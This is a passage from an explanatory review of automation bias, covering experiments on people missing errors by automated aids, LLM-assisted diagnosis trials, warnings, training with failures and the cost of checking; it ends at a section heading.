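# How to Get People to Check Automated Systems Better: What Has Been Tested, What Works and What It Costs

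## How people miss machine errors, and how a remedy is scored

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers have found it in pilots, radiologists and students running simulated control rooms. It matters because most automated systems give warnings or recommendations but leave a person responsible for the outcome, and that person has to notice when the system is wrong. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how often people miss these errors and have tested remedies ranging from simple warnings to redesigned displays and training with real failures.

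The problem now extends well beyond cockpits and control rooms. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and note that these systems still fail at some tasks that look simple. Each user has to decide when to check an answer.

### Terms

Suppose a clerk uses a program to help pay a company's suppliers. The program compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, flags the invoice if something looks wrong, and recommends a correction. The clerk can open the purchase order and delivery note herself before she releases the money.

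An omission error occurs when she misses a problem because the program did not flag it. For example, a supplier bills the same delivery twice, no flag appears, and she pays twice. A commission error occurs when she follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the program flags a correct invoice for $1,400 and proposes $2,400, and she pays $2,400 although the delivery note supports the lower figure. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on five experiments for NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the same two categories. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two cases that differ in an important way, since one person never checks the directive and the other follows it despite contrary evidence.

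Both errors are forms of overreliance, which means accepting machine outputs that are wrong. The absence of a flag counts as an output, since it means the program found nothing. Underreliance means rejecting outputs that are correct. For example, after a week in which the program makes many errors, the clerk stops trusting it and holds back invoices that it processed correctly, and each hold is a false rejection. Some older papers use "misuse" and "disuse" of automation for roughly the same pair.

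Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants, whether or not an error results. Suppose the program gets one invoice in fifty wrong and a wrong payment costs $1,000. A clerk who never opens a delivery note is complacent, even in a week when nothing goes wrong. If the program failed once in ten million invoices, the same behaviour might be sensible. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that calling operators complacent passes judgement on them, and that many errors that look like complacency have other causes, some of which affect even people who distrust the machine.

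### The same task with and without an aid

People also miss events when they work without automation, so a missed event in an automated setting is weak evidence by itself that the automation caused it. Skitka therefore tested the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

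Each student faced 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had to find the same six events with no prompt, so a general lapse of attention cannot explain the gap. Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing an event, but this lenient rule applied to both groups.

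In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter of participants followed all six.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided group averaged about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly (83.03 against 71.85), and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed.

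That total weights every event equally, which is a strong assumption. If each mistake on the twelve events had mattered about 1.8 times as much as one on the other 88, the advantage would have disappeared. In some workplaces, the cases a machine gets wrong could also be the unusual and expensive ones.

The aided students scored 88.67 on average, and a person who did exactly what the aid announced would have scored 88. The students responded correctly to about 5.6 of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but they also got about five events wrong on which the aid had been right. Some of those five may have been slow or clumsy responses rather than deliberate rejections of the aid's advice, and the published averages do not separate the two. Still, human supervision added less than one correct response in 100 to what obeying the aid would have achieved, even though the gauges and the map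 gave enough information for a perfect score.

Too much faith in the aid does not seem to explain the errors. On average, the students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still left much of the watching to it. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the map and the gauges. This is a correlation among 39 people, and those who had relied on the aid may have just been describing what they had done.

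The aid also freed up little attention for other work. The two groups found the task equally difficult, reported equal effort and followed the moving target equally well.

### Three routes to a commission error

A person may follow a wrong recommendation because she never looks at the evidence against it, because she looks but doesn't take it in, or because she takes it in and trusts the machine anyway. The clerk, for example, might leave the delivery note unopened, open it but not notice the $1,400, or read the figure correctly and assume that the program accounts for a surcharge.

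Skitka tried to separate failing to look at the gauges from discounting them by telling participants what the gauges showed. In three further studies, a total of 200 students read a scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The scenarios involved an aircraft with a failing engine, a car that might be overheating, and a nuclear reactor under the student's control. The students learned how reliable each source was and then chose which to follow, over a series of variations. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

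When the students had both sources in front of them, they showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario they mostly followed the more reliable source. In the other two they tended to follow whichever source told them to do something, and it made little difference whether that was the computer or the gauges. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people fail to check. She found this encouraging, because a habit of not looking should be easier to correct than a habit of dismissing what one sees.

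The conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The scenarios stated the contradiction in plain words, with reliability figures, to people who had nothing else to do. A study like this cannot detect people who look at information without taking it in. The averages also hid individual leanings. In the aircraft scenario, the scores formed two clusters on either side of zero, one favoring the gauges and the other favoring the computer.

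A better test requires a record of which readings people opened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) kept one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and the aid offered a diagnosis. The readings needed to confirm or refute it were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to check the diagnosis for each fault, so they could tell from the clicks whether someone had checked completely.

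In the first experiment, 42 participants worked with one of three versions of an aid, which differed in how much of the job they took over, and 14 worked without an aid. Everyone had trained for hours and passed a test. The aided participants had also been explicitly warned to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 unaided participants diagnosed it correctly. Of the 18, seven had skipped at least some of the necessary readings. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

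Participants who caught the error differed from those who missed it in how long they spent on each reading, not in how much they checked. The two groups worked at similar speeds before the failure. When the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept the same pace.

Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the eleven had looked without seeing, although they described the first experiment as "not fully conclusive" on this point. Anyone who notices a contradiction will probably stop to study it, so noticing may have caused the longer looks rather than the other way round. A rule forcing everybody to look for longer might therefore not have helped the eleven.

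The second experiment addressed the question directly. Its 88 participants used the most automated version of the aid, and half had already seen it fail once, which reduced later errors. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

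This time only eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth person could report all the contradictory information but had followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

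These numbers are too small to establish how common each route is. Over the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence, but in earlier experiments on the same kind of task, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, most of the errors came from incomplete checking. The recall test also can't distinguish someone who never took in the nitrogen flow reading from someone who read it correctly, accepted the aid's diagnosis for some other reason, and then misremembered the reading so that it fit. There is good evidence that people open contradictory information and still go wrong, but weaker evidence about exactly how they process that information.

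A remedy can get people to open more documents or tick more boxes without helping them catch more errors. In the first experiment, participants opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was reliable, but at the next failure 43% of them made a mistake by following the aid. Suppose that the clerk's employer disables the payment button until she has opened the delivery note. The rule ensures that she opens the note but not that she reads it, and it doesn't help if she reads the note and believes the program instead.

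### Routes to an omission error

With an omission error there is no recommendation to verify, so the error happens in slightly different ways. Alberdi and colleagues drew on the research literature and their own case study of breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. They suggest three ways, which they present as conjectures, and they don't claim the list is complete.

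The reader may cut the search short and examine unmarked areas less thoroughly. She may also give the absence of a mark more weight than the designers intended, for example by dropping a recall because the software marked nothing. The screening procedure studied did not allow readers to do this if they had decided on the recall before seeing the marks.

The remaining possibility is that the software changes how a reader judges what she sees. Working alone, she might recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious feature, to be safe. With the software, she may come to require stronger signs before recalling a patient whose image it has not marked, even though she has searched the whole image and seen the feature.

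Readers can miss these errors without being careless. If the software usually marks cancers, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one, and a reader who takes account of that is reasoning correctly, though she will still miss some cancers she would have caught alone. The software can also cause errors when readers don't trust it. False marks take time to examine, which leaves less time for the rest of the image, and a correct mark among several obviously false ones is easy to dismiss. In the screening study, some readers made more errors on some cases with the software than without it, and this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted it.

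A remedy may block only one of the mechanisms that lead people to miss machine errors. Alberdi and colleagues warn that it may bring no benefit at all if a different mechanism was causing most of the misses.

### What to measure

The most direct measure of a remedy is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that people detect and do not act on. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, it was 57% (24 of 42 people). In Skitka's NASA study, it was 59% for unannounced events and about 35% for wrong instructions. These figures are not quite comparable because Skitka gave each person several failures of each kind, while the 57% measures how people responded to the first failure they met, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to the hundredth.

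The catch rate also doesn't measure how people treat the machine's correct outputs. Holding back every invoice would catch every error, but it would be useless as a check because it would also hold back every correct invoice. Any report of a higher catch rate should therefore also give the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that people override or discard. Neither experiment reports this rate separately, but one can infer that it was very low in the life-support simulation, because aided participants ordered the right repair at the first attempt for nearly all the faults that the aid had diagnosed correctly.

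The rate of false rejections does not measure how much harm each one does, and that harm may grow as their number rises. In a screening programme, a few unnecessary recalls mean a few anxious patients and some extra tests. Alberdi and colleagues point out that too many can leave the programme unable to cope with the patients who do have cancer.

Verification effort is the amount of independent information that people consult before they act. It is easy to log but, as the eleven participants showed, it doesn't measure whether anyone absorbed the information. A drop in effort can also be mistaken for growing complacency. Over the session, Manzey and colleagues saw participants open fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis, but keep opening the strictly necessary ones at the same rate. The participants had mostly learned which readings they could do without.

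Time is the simplest measure of the burden that checking adds. The life-support studies measured it from the alarm to the first repair order. A longer interval may include careful comparison, hesitation or work on something else, and its length alone doesn't distinguish them. Employers can put a price on time, which they can't do with the other measures.

Workload is the strain of the job, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or by performance on a second task. Manzey and colleagues used both. Participants rated their workload on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index, and while dealing with faults they also had to write down a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. With an aid, they got better at remembering the carbon dioxide reading but did not react to the icon significantly faster or slower, so a study that used only the icon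 would have found no effect on spare capacity. A rise in workload is also hard to judge without the catch rate, because a remedy that makes people think harder ought to feel like harder work.

The last measure is acceptance, which covers whether people like a remedy, trust it and would keep using it after the experiment. The other gains will not last without some acceptance, since people find ways around procedures they resent. But acceptance is poor evidence that a remedy works. In the NASA study, the participants who made more omission and commission errors were also more convinced that the aid had made them accurate. Acceptance of the remedy is also different from trust in the machine, which a good remedy might well lower. Studies that measure only trust in the machine cannot show whether people would put up with the extra checking.

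### Net gain per item

Whether a remedy is worth having depends on several of these measures at once, and also on how often the machine is wrong. Alberdi and colleagues make the general point that the net benefit of a tool depends on how common each kind of case is and on what the errors in it cost. A short formula expresses the same reasoning for a remedy. It is ordinary expected-cost arithmetic and not a finding from any of the experiments:

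net gain per item = e·Δd·L − (1 − e)·Δf·M − c

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, Δd is the rise in the catch rate that the remedy produces, and L is the loss from a missed error. The first term is the loss that the remedy prevents on an average item. The second term covers the correct outputs, whose share is 1 − e. Δf is the rise in false rejections among them, and M is the loss from each false rejection. The last term, c, is the added cost of checking each item.

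Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk's employer introduces a new checking procedure. It raises her catch rate by 30 percentage points (Δd = 0.30), and a missed error costs $1,000. It also leads her to hold back one more correct invoice in every hundred (Δf = 0.01), each of which costs $50 in late fees and phone calls. The procedure takes 50 seconds per invoice, which costs $0.50 at her wage of $36 an hour.

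| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | Losses prevented | Cost of added false rejections | Cost of checking | Net gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.00 | $0.49 | $0.50 | $5.01 |
| 0.33% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | about $0 |
| 0.1% | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.70 |

The procedure and the clerk are the same in every row. If the program gets one invoice in fifty wrong, the employer gains about $5.01 per invoice. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the employer loses about $0.70. The break-even point lies near 0.33%, or one wrong invoice in 300. Setting the formula to zero gives this point in general:

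break-even e = (Δf·M + c) / (Δd·L + Δf·M)

The break-even point depends on how much the procedure raises the catch rate, how long checking takes and how much a missed error costs. If the procedure raised the catch rate by only 10 points, the break-even point would rise to about 1%. If checking took five minutes instead of 50 seconds, the cost per invoice would be $3.00 and the break-even point about 1.2%. If a missed error cost $1 million, as it might in medicine or aviation, the original procedure would pay for itself with one wrong output in 300,000. A remedy can therefore be worth using in a cockpit but not in an accounts department, even if it changes people's behaviour by the same amount in both.

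Suppose the clerk uses spot checks to save money, applying the procedure to one invoice in ten, chosen at random, and handling the rest as before. The cost of checking falls to a tenth, but so do the rise in the catch rate and the rise in false rejections. Because all three terms in the formula shrink by the same factor, the break-even point doesn't change. Checking fewer invoices moves that point only if the chosen ones are more likely than average to be wrong, or if the spot checks change how carefully she treats the others.

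The formula treats Δd as fixed for a given remedy, but people may well detect a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Laboratory studies tend to use high error rates because they would otherwise need enormous numbers of trials. In the NASA study, for example, the aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. An improvement measured under those conditions may not carry over to a system that fails once in 5,000 cases, where the net gain is also most easily lost.

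The calculation also uses averages. Alberdi and colleagues observe that a medical aid could lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for the average patient of a particular age or ethnic group, or improve most doctors' decisions but worsen those of a few. L may also differ between kinds of cases, and missing the rare, difficult ones may do the most harm. Calculating the gain separately for each group of cases or users would address this, if catch rates and false rejections have been recorded in that much detail.

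## Warnings, instructions and lectures

The cheapest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. A sentence in the clerk's manual costs almost nothing per invoice, so even a slight net improvement in her checking would justify it. A 20-hour course would have to improve her checking more to justify its cost. Researchers have tested short texts, spoken briefings, lectures and courses on students, pilots and doctors, with mostly disappointing results and a few partial successes.

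### Three briefings in a flight simulator

In another experiment for the same NASA report, Skitka compared three ways of briefing people before they used the automated aid. The 144 students flew the same kind of simulated flights as before, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive six times.

As in the earlier experiment, all the students heard a general warning that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map could not. Some students also heard that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others heard that they must. A third group heard the order to check, along with an explanation that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. Their briefing described omission and commission errors and said students could avoid them by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent and by verifying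 each directive. Half of the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

On average the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The briefing, the prompt and the presence of a second person had no significant effect on these omission errors. Of the three, only the briefing had a significant effect on commission errors.

| What the students heard about checking | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Catch rate |
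|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 57% |

Students who were told that people tend to follow wrong directives, and who were also ordered to check, made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the usual briefing. They still followed 43% of the wrong directives minutes later.

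Skitka reports that these students did significantly better than both of the other groups. They averaged 1.25 fewer errors than the students told they could check, a large difference compared with the variation between crews. They also averaged 0.72 fewer errors than the students told they must check, but this difference is less certain. Its standard error is about 0.5 errors, estimated roughly from the published averages and standard deviations and assuming 32 crews in each group. Only this second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because both groups were ordered to check.

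The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from ordering students to check. Students who were required to check followed an average of about 0.5 fewer wrong directives than students who were allowed to check but not required to, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The explanation may have helped with only one type of error because a directive gives people an obvious moment to check. A student who remembers the briefing can look at the gauge before she presses the button. To catch an unannounced event, she would have to keep watching the gauges and the map throughout the flight while still tracking the target. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference between the two types of error when they published the crew study in a journal in 2000.

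Skitka reports how many wrong directives the students followed, but not how many correct ones they ignored, so the false rejection rate is missing for the one briefing that worked. Students who had simply become less willing to obey the aid would also have followed fewer wrong directives.

The finding that a second person didn't help also needs qualifying. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help monitor the instruments, but also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties and took attention away from the instruments. The experiment suggests that a busy second person adds little, but it doesn't show what a second person with nothing else to do would have added.

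### Professional crews and the case against training

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) tested the same bias training and prompts to verify with professional crews in a cockpit setting. Neither had any effect, although pilots have more reason to care about a missed waypoint than students in a laboratory do.

The best predictors of how well the pilots did were their performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event. The link with control-leg performance may mean that a briefing does little to change the checking habits pilots have built up over years of flying. The link with importance is more reassuring, since it suggests that pilots attend more closely to events that matter.

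After a false engine fire warning, pilots also still remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, an error earlier studies had called phantom memory. A briefing that urges pilots to verify may do little if they believe they already have.

Mosier et al. conclude that automation bias persists in crews as it does in people working alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. According to Skitka's report, a parallel study of pilots at NASA Ames, apparently the one by Mosier et al., had no matching group of pilots working alone. If so, the comparison depends on error rates from earlier experiments.

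Nine years later, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

If "prevented" means eliminated, the experiments above support the review's claim. If the claim is that instruction has no effect at all, the student experiment is evidence against it, since one briefing did reduce commission errors. But that is only one result, and it did not carry over to professional crews. "Training" also covers much more than briefings. In the life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues published two years after the review, participants who had already seen the aid fail made fewer errors later.

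In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention, and that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task. This is a plausible reason why warnings and instructions have such limited effects, since a briefing can change what people know about an aid but doesn't free up attention for checking it. If so, instruction should help most when checking is quick and people know when to do it, which fits the pattern in Skitka's student experiment.

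### Courses and lectures on AI for doctors

More recent studies look at longer instruction and at large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

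Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases. Alongside their usual resources, they could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

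Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the altered group was still sound. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, and those cases were no harder than the rest, physicians got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of them. The averages also include physicians who never saw the advice and so could not have been misled by it. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

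The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. Because it had no group of untrained doctors, it can't show whether the course helped at all. The same limit applies to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial in which all 60 participants had AI training.

The study also had no group working without ChatGPT. A physician who ignored every incorrect recommendation could still score lower than a colleague who was helped by correct ones, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect missing help rather than automation bias.

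Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied a much lighter form of instruction in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. Second-year medical students attended an introductory lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then worked through a diagnostic case with a chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they had access to it. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The students who started out weakest gained the most.

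Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the chatbot had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. But students were asked how much the chatbot influenced them, not whether that influence was helpful. Anyone who changes a ranking after using a chatbot can truthfully report being influenced, even if she doubts the result.

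This study also had no comparison group without the lecture. 26 students did worse after using a chatbot even though they had heard about its limitations, but it is unclear whether more would have done worse without the lecture. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion, which is reasonable advice, but their pilot was not designed to test it.

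### A warning and a reminder of responsibility in hiring

Few employers will put their staff through a 20-hour course, and many will give them only a paragraph of text. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two such paragraphs against a control text. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard showed ten applicants and an AI assessment of how well each fitted the position. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five.

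The researchers built three errors into the dashboard for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". To find these errors, participants had to go from the opening screen to the applicants' individual pages, which gave an overview and, one click further, details of education, abilities and personality. A separate page had the transcript of a chatbot interview about the applicant's personality.

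The control group read only instructions for navigating the dashboard. The error-warning group also read how the AI had extracted information from the applications and compared it with the job requirements. They were warned that studies of similar systems had found errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding.

The responsibility group read about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the selection. They expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

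Both texts had some effect on the reasons participants gave for checking. On a five-point scale, the error-warning group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked because the system might be wrong (4.03 against 3.00). The responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64). But the responsibility group did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure.

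The error warning increased checking in some cases. For the first job, participants who had read it opened an average of 15.2 detailed applicant pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, they opened more interview transcripts than the control group and spent 32 seconds on them, compared with 15.

This is fairly thin evidence of better checking. Kupfer and colleagues report 18 measures of activity across the two jobs, and only four differed significantly between the error-warning and control groups. Three of those four concern the interview transcripts, where participants could not have found the planted errors. The error-warning group spent less time on the applicants' overview pages than the control group did, averaging 121 seconds compared with 234 for the first job.

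Neither text led to better choices either. The error-warning group picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job. The control group picked 4.10 and 4.46, and the responsibility group 4.16 and 4.19. None of these differences was significant. The task was rather easy, as Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge, so a warning could not have improved the results much.

Across all participants, those who spent more time on the applicants' pages and opened more of them chose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. But this may be because people who take a task seriously both open more pages and judge applicants better, so increasing checking won't necessarily improve decisions. The warning seems to have increased clicks without improving judgement.

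The error-warning group also rated their decisions more highly than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72). Two of the four questions on this scale asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted assessments unchecked, so the rating partly reflects how much they checked. If it also reflects confidence, a warning could make reviewers more certain of their decisions without improving them.

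Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard. Half of the participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw the percentage spent less time on the opening screen, but they checked the other pages about as much and chose equally well.

### General and specific warnings

In both Skitka's student experiment and the hiring experiment, ordering people to verify had no clear effect when the order didn't explain how errors happen. The responsibility text closely resembles Skitka's "must check" briefing, with a legal citation added. The two texts that had some effect both ordered people to verify and told them what could go wrong.

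The two texts gave different information, though. Skitka's students already knew that the aid could miss events and give wrong directives, and with only this general warning they followed 64% of the wrong directives. The more effective briefing described the mistake they were likely to make and how to avoid it. The error warning in the hiring experiment described how the system worked and mentioned only that errors might occur. Both texts changed several things at once, so these experiments can't show which change mattered. My best guess is that people make more use of a warning when it is tied to a particular action, but none of these experiments tested that separately.

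None of these warnings identified the cases where the machine was likely to be wrong. Kupfer and colleagues could have told participants that the dashboard does not recognise the title "Magister", so that they knew which applicants to look at again. A warning like this doesn't depend on making people more careful in general, because it directs the care they already take to the likely errors.

Suppose the clerk's program gets ten invoices wrong out of 1,000, and eight of those are among the 100 invoices in a foreign currency. Checking all 1,000 with the procedure from the earlier example, at $0.50 each, would cost $500 and cover all ten errors. Checking only the foreign-currency invoices would cost $50 and cover eight. The error rate is 8% among the foreign-currency invoices and about 0.22% among the others. The procedure broke even at an error rate of about 0.33%, so it would pay for itself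 on the foreign-currency invoices but not on the rest.

Someone has to discover a pattern of errors before a specific warning can be written, and a software update can make the warning obsolete without anyone noticing. The clerk may also take the warning as reassurance about the other 900 invoices, much as a radiologist may be too reassured by an unmarked image, and this could make the two remaining errors harder to catch.

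### What it costs to tell people

The most visible cost of training is wages for the hours it takes. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues spent a total of 880 hours on their course. But the cost per decision can still be small. At the clerk's wage of $36 an hour, a 20-hour course costs $720 of her time, or less than four cents an invoice if she then processes 20,000. For people who make many similar decisions, whether the training works and how long the effect lasts matter more than the cost.

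These experiments provide almost no evidence about how long any effect of the instructions lasts, because Skitka's and Kupfer's teams both tested people in the same session in which they received them. Kupfer and colleagues advise employers to repeat warnings regularly, because people may become less careful when a system has run without errors for a long time. This seems sensible, but they did not test it, and people may soon stop reading a warning that they see every week.

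General distrust is the more serious drawback. Suppose a briefing raises the clerk's catch rate by 21 percentage points, as the explanation did for wrong directives in Skitka's experiment, and the program gets 1% of invoices wrong. With the costs from the earlier example ($1,000 for a missed error and $50 for a false rejection), the briefing prevents losses of about $2.10 per invoice. Holding back an extra 4.2% of the correct invoices would cancel that gain. If the program gets only one invoice in 1,000 wrong, an extra 0.4% would cancel it.

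None of the studies above reports the false rejection rate separately. The hiring experiment comes closest, because a participant who dropped a suitable applicant out of general suspicion would have lost a point. The error-warning group did not score significantly worse than the control group, so the warning did no detectable harm. This is only mildly reassuring because the task was easy, and it is weak evidence of how people would respond to repeated warnings about a system that is almost always right.

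### Awareness of automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this possible tendency, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Providers must also enable those people to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

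These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The clause on automation bias requires awareness of the bias but sets no minimum catch rate. Skitka's best-briefed students had that awareness but missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. If a provider responds only by adding a paragraph to the user manual, the experiments give little reason to expect overseers to catch many more errors.

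## Training with real failures

In failure exposure, the aid misses a problem or gives wrong advice during training, and the trainee has to deal with the consequences. Trainees experience a failure instead of only being told in a briefing that the machine can fail. The clerk's employer could use a practice batch of invoices in which the program overlooks a double bill.

Most of the evidence comes from Berlin, where Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues tested this training on the same simulated life-support system they used to study how people check a diagnosis. Everyone in the experiments below was warned that the aid could fail, so the comparisons measure what experiencing failures adds to that warning.

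### The AutoCAMS task

In the simulation, called AutoCAMS, equipment automatically keeps oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set ranges until a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. The aid should then sound an alarm, name the fault and list the steps for dealing with it. Depending on the version, participants either carry out those steps by hand or only confirm them. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

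The aid can therefore fail by missing a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or by sounding the alarm but naming the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error. The participant can detect either failure by clicking on the hidden readings, which include tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes.

The researchers use the log of clicks to measure two kinds of checking. During quiet periods, they measure how closely someone watches for faults the aid may have missed by counting clicks per minute over the last two minutes before each fault. After an alarm, they measure how thoroughly someone checks the diagnosis by calculating the share of the necessary readings that the person clicks on. Clicks don't measure whether the person takes in the readings.

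### Missed alarms in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of missed alarms. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the set procedure for detecting faults. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the diagnostic aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred.

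For half of the students, the aid diagnosed all ten faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. The experimenter asked these students to write down each fault they found and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done, so the aid's misses were hard to overlook.

The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. If the aid missed a fault and a student did not respond before a reading left its permitted range, this counted as an omission error.

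| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Clicks per minute in quiet periods | 14.43 | 19.06 |

The difference at the first missed alarm is very large for a training effect, but it is based on few people. The percentages fit counts of 8 out of 10 and 2 out of 11, which leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for. Even if both had been in the warned group and had noticed the fault, 67% of that group would still have missed it.

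The exposed students also opened about a third more readings in quiet periods before the aid first failed in the test, which suggests they had changed how they watched the system. However, students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more beforehand than those who didn't, so the extra checking may not explain the better detection.

By the second missed alarm, the two groups performed almost equally well. The warned students had by then experienced one missed alarm, which seems to have taught them about as much as two failures in training had taught the others. On these figures, the training mainly spared people from having to learn from the first failure that counted. This benefit is large if that failure could kill someone, and much smaller if it would cost a few dollars.

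To learn on the job, people also have to find out that they missed something. In AutoCAMS, an undetected fault soon pushes the oxygen or pressure out of range. But a supplier who has been paid twice may never mention it, and then the clerk learns nothing from the program's failure.

### Exposure to one failure does little for the other

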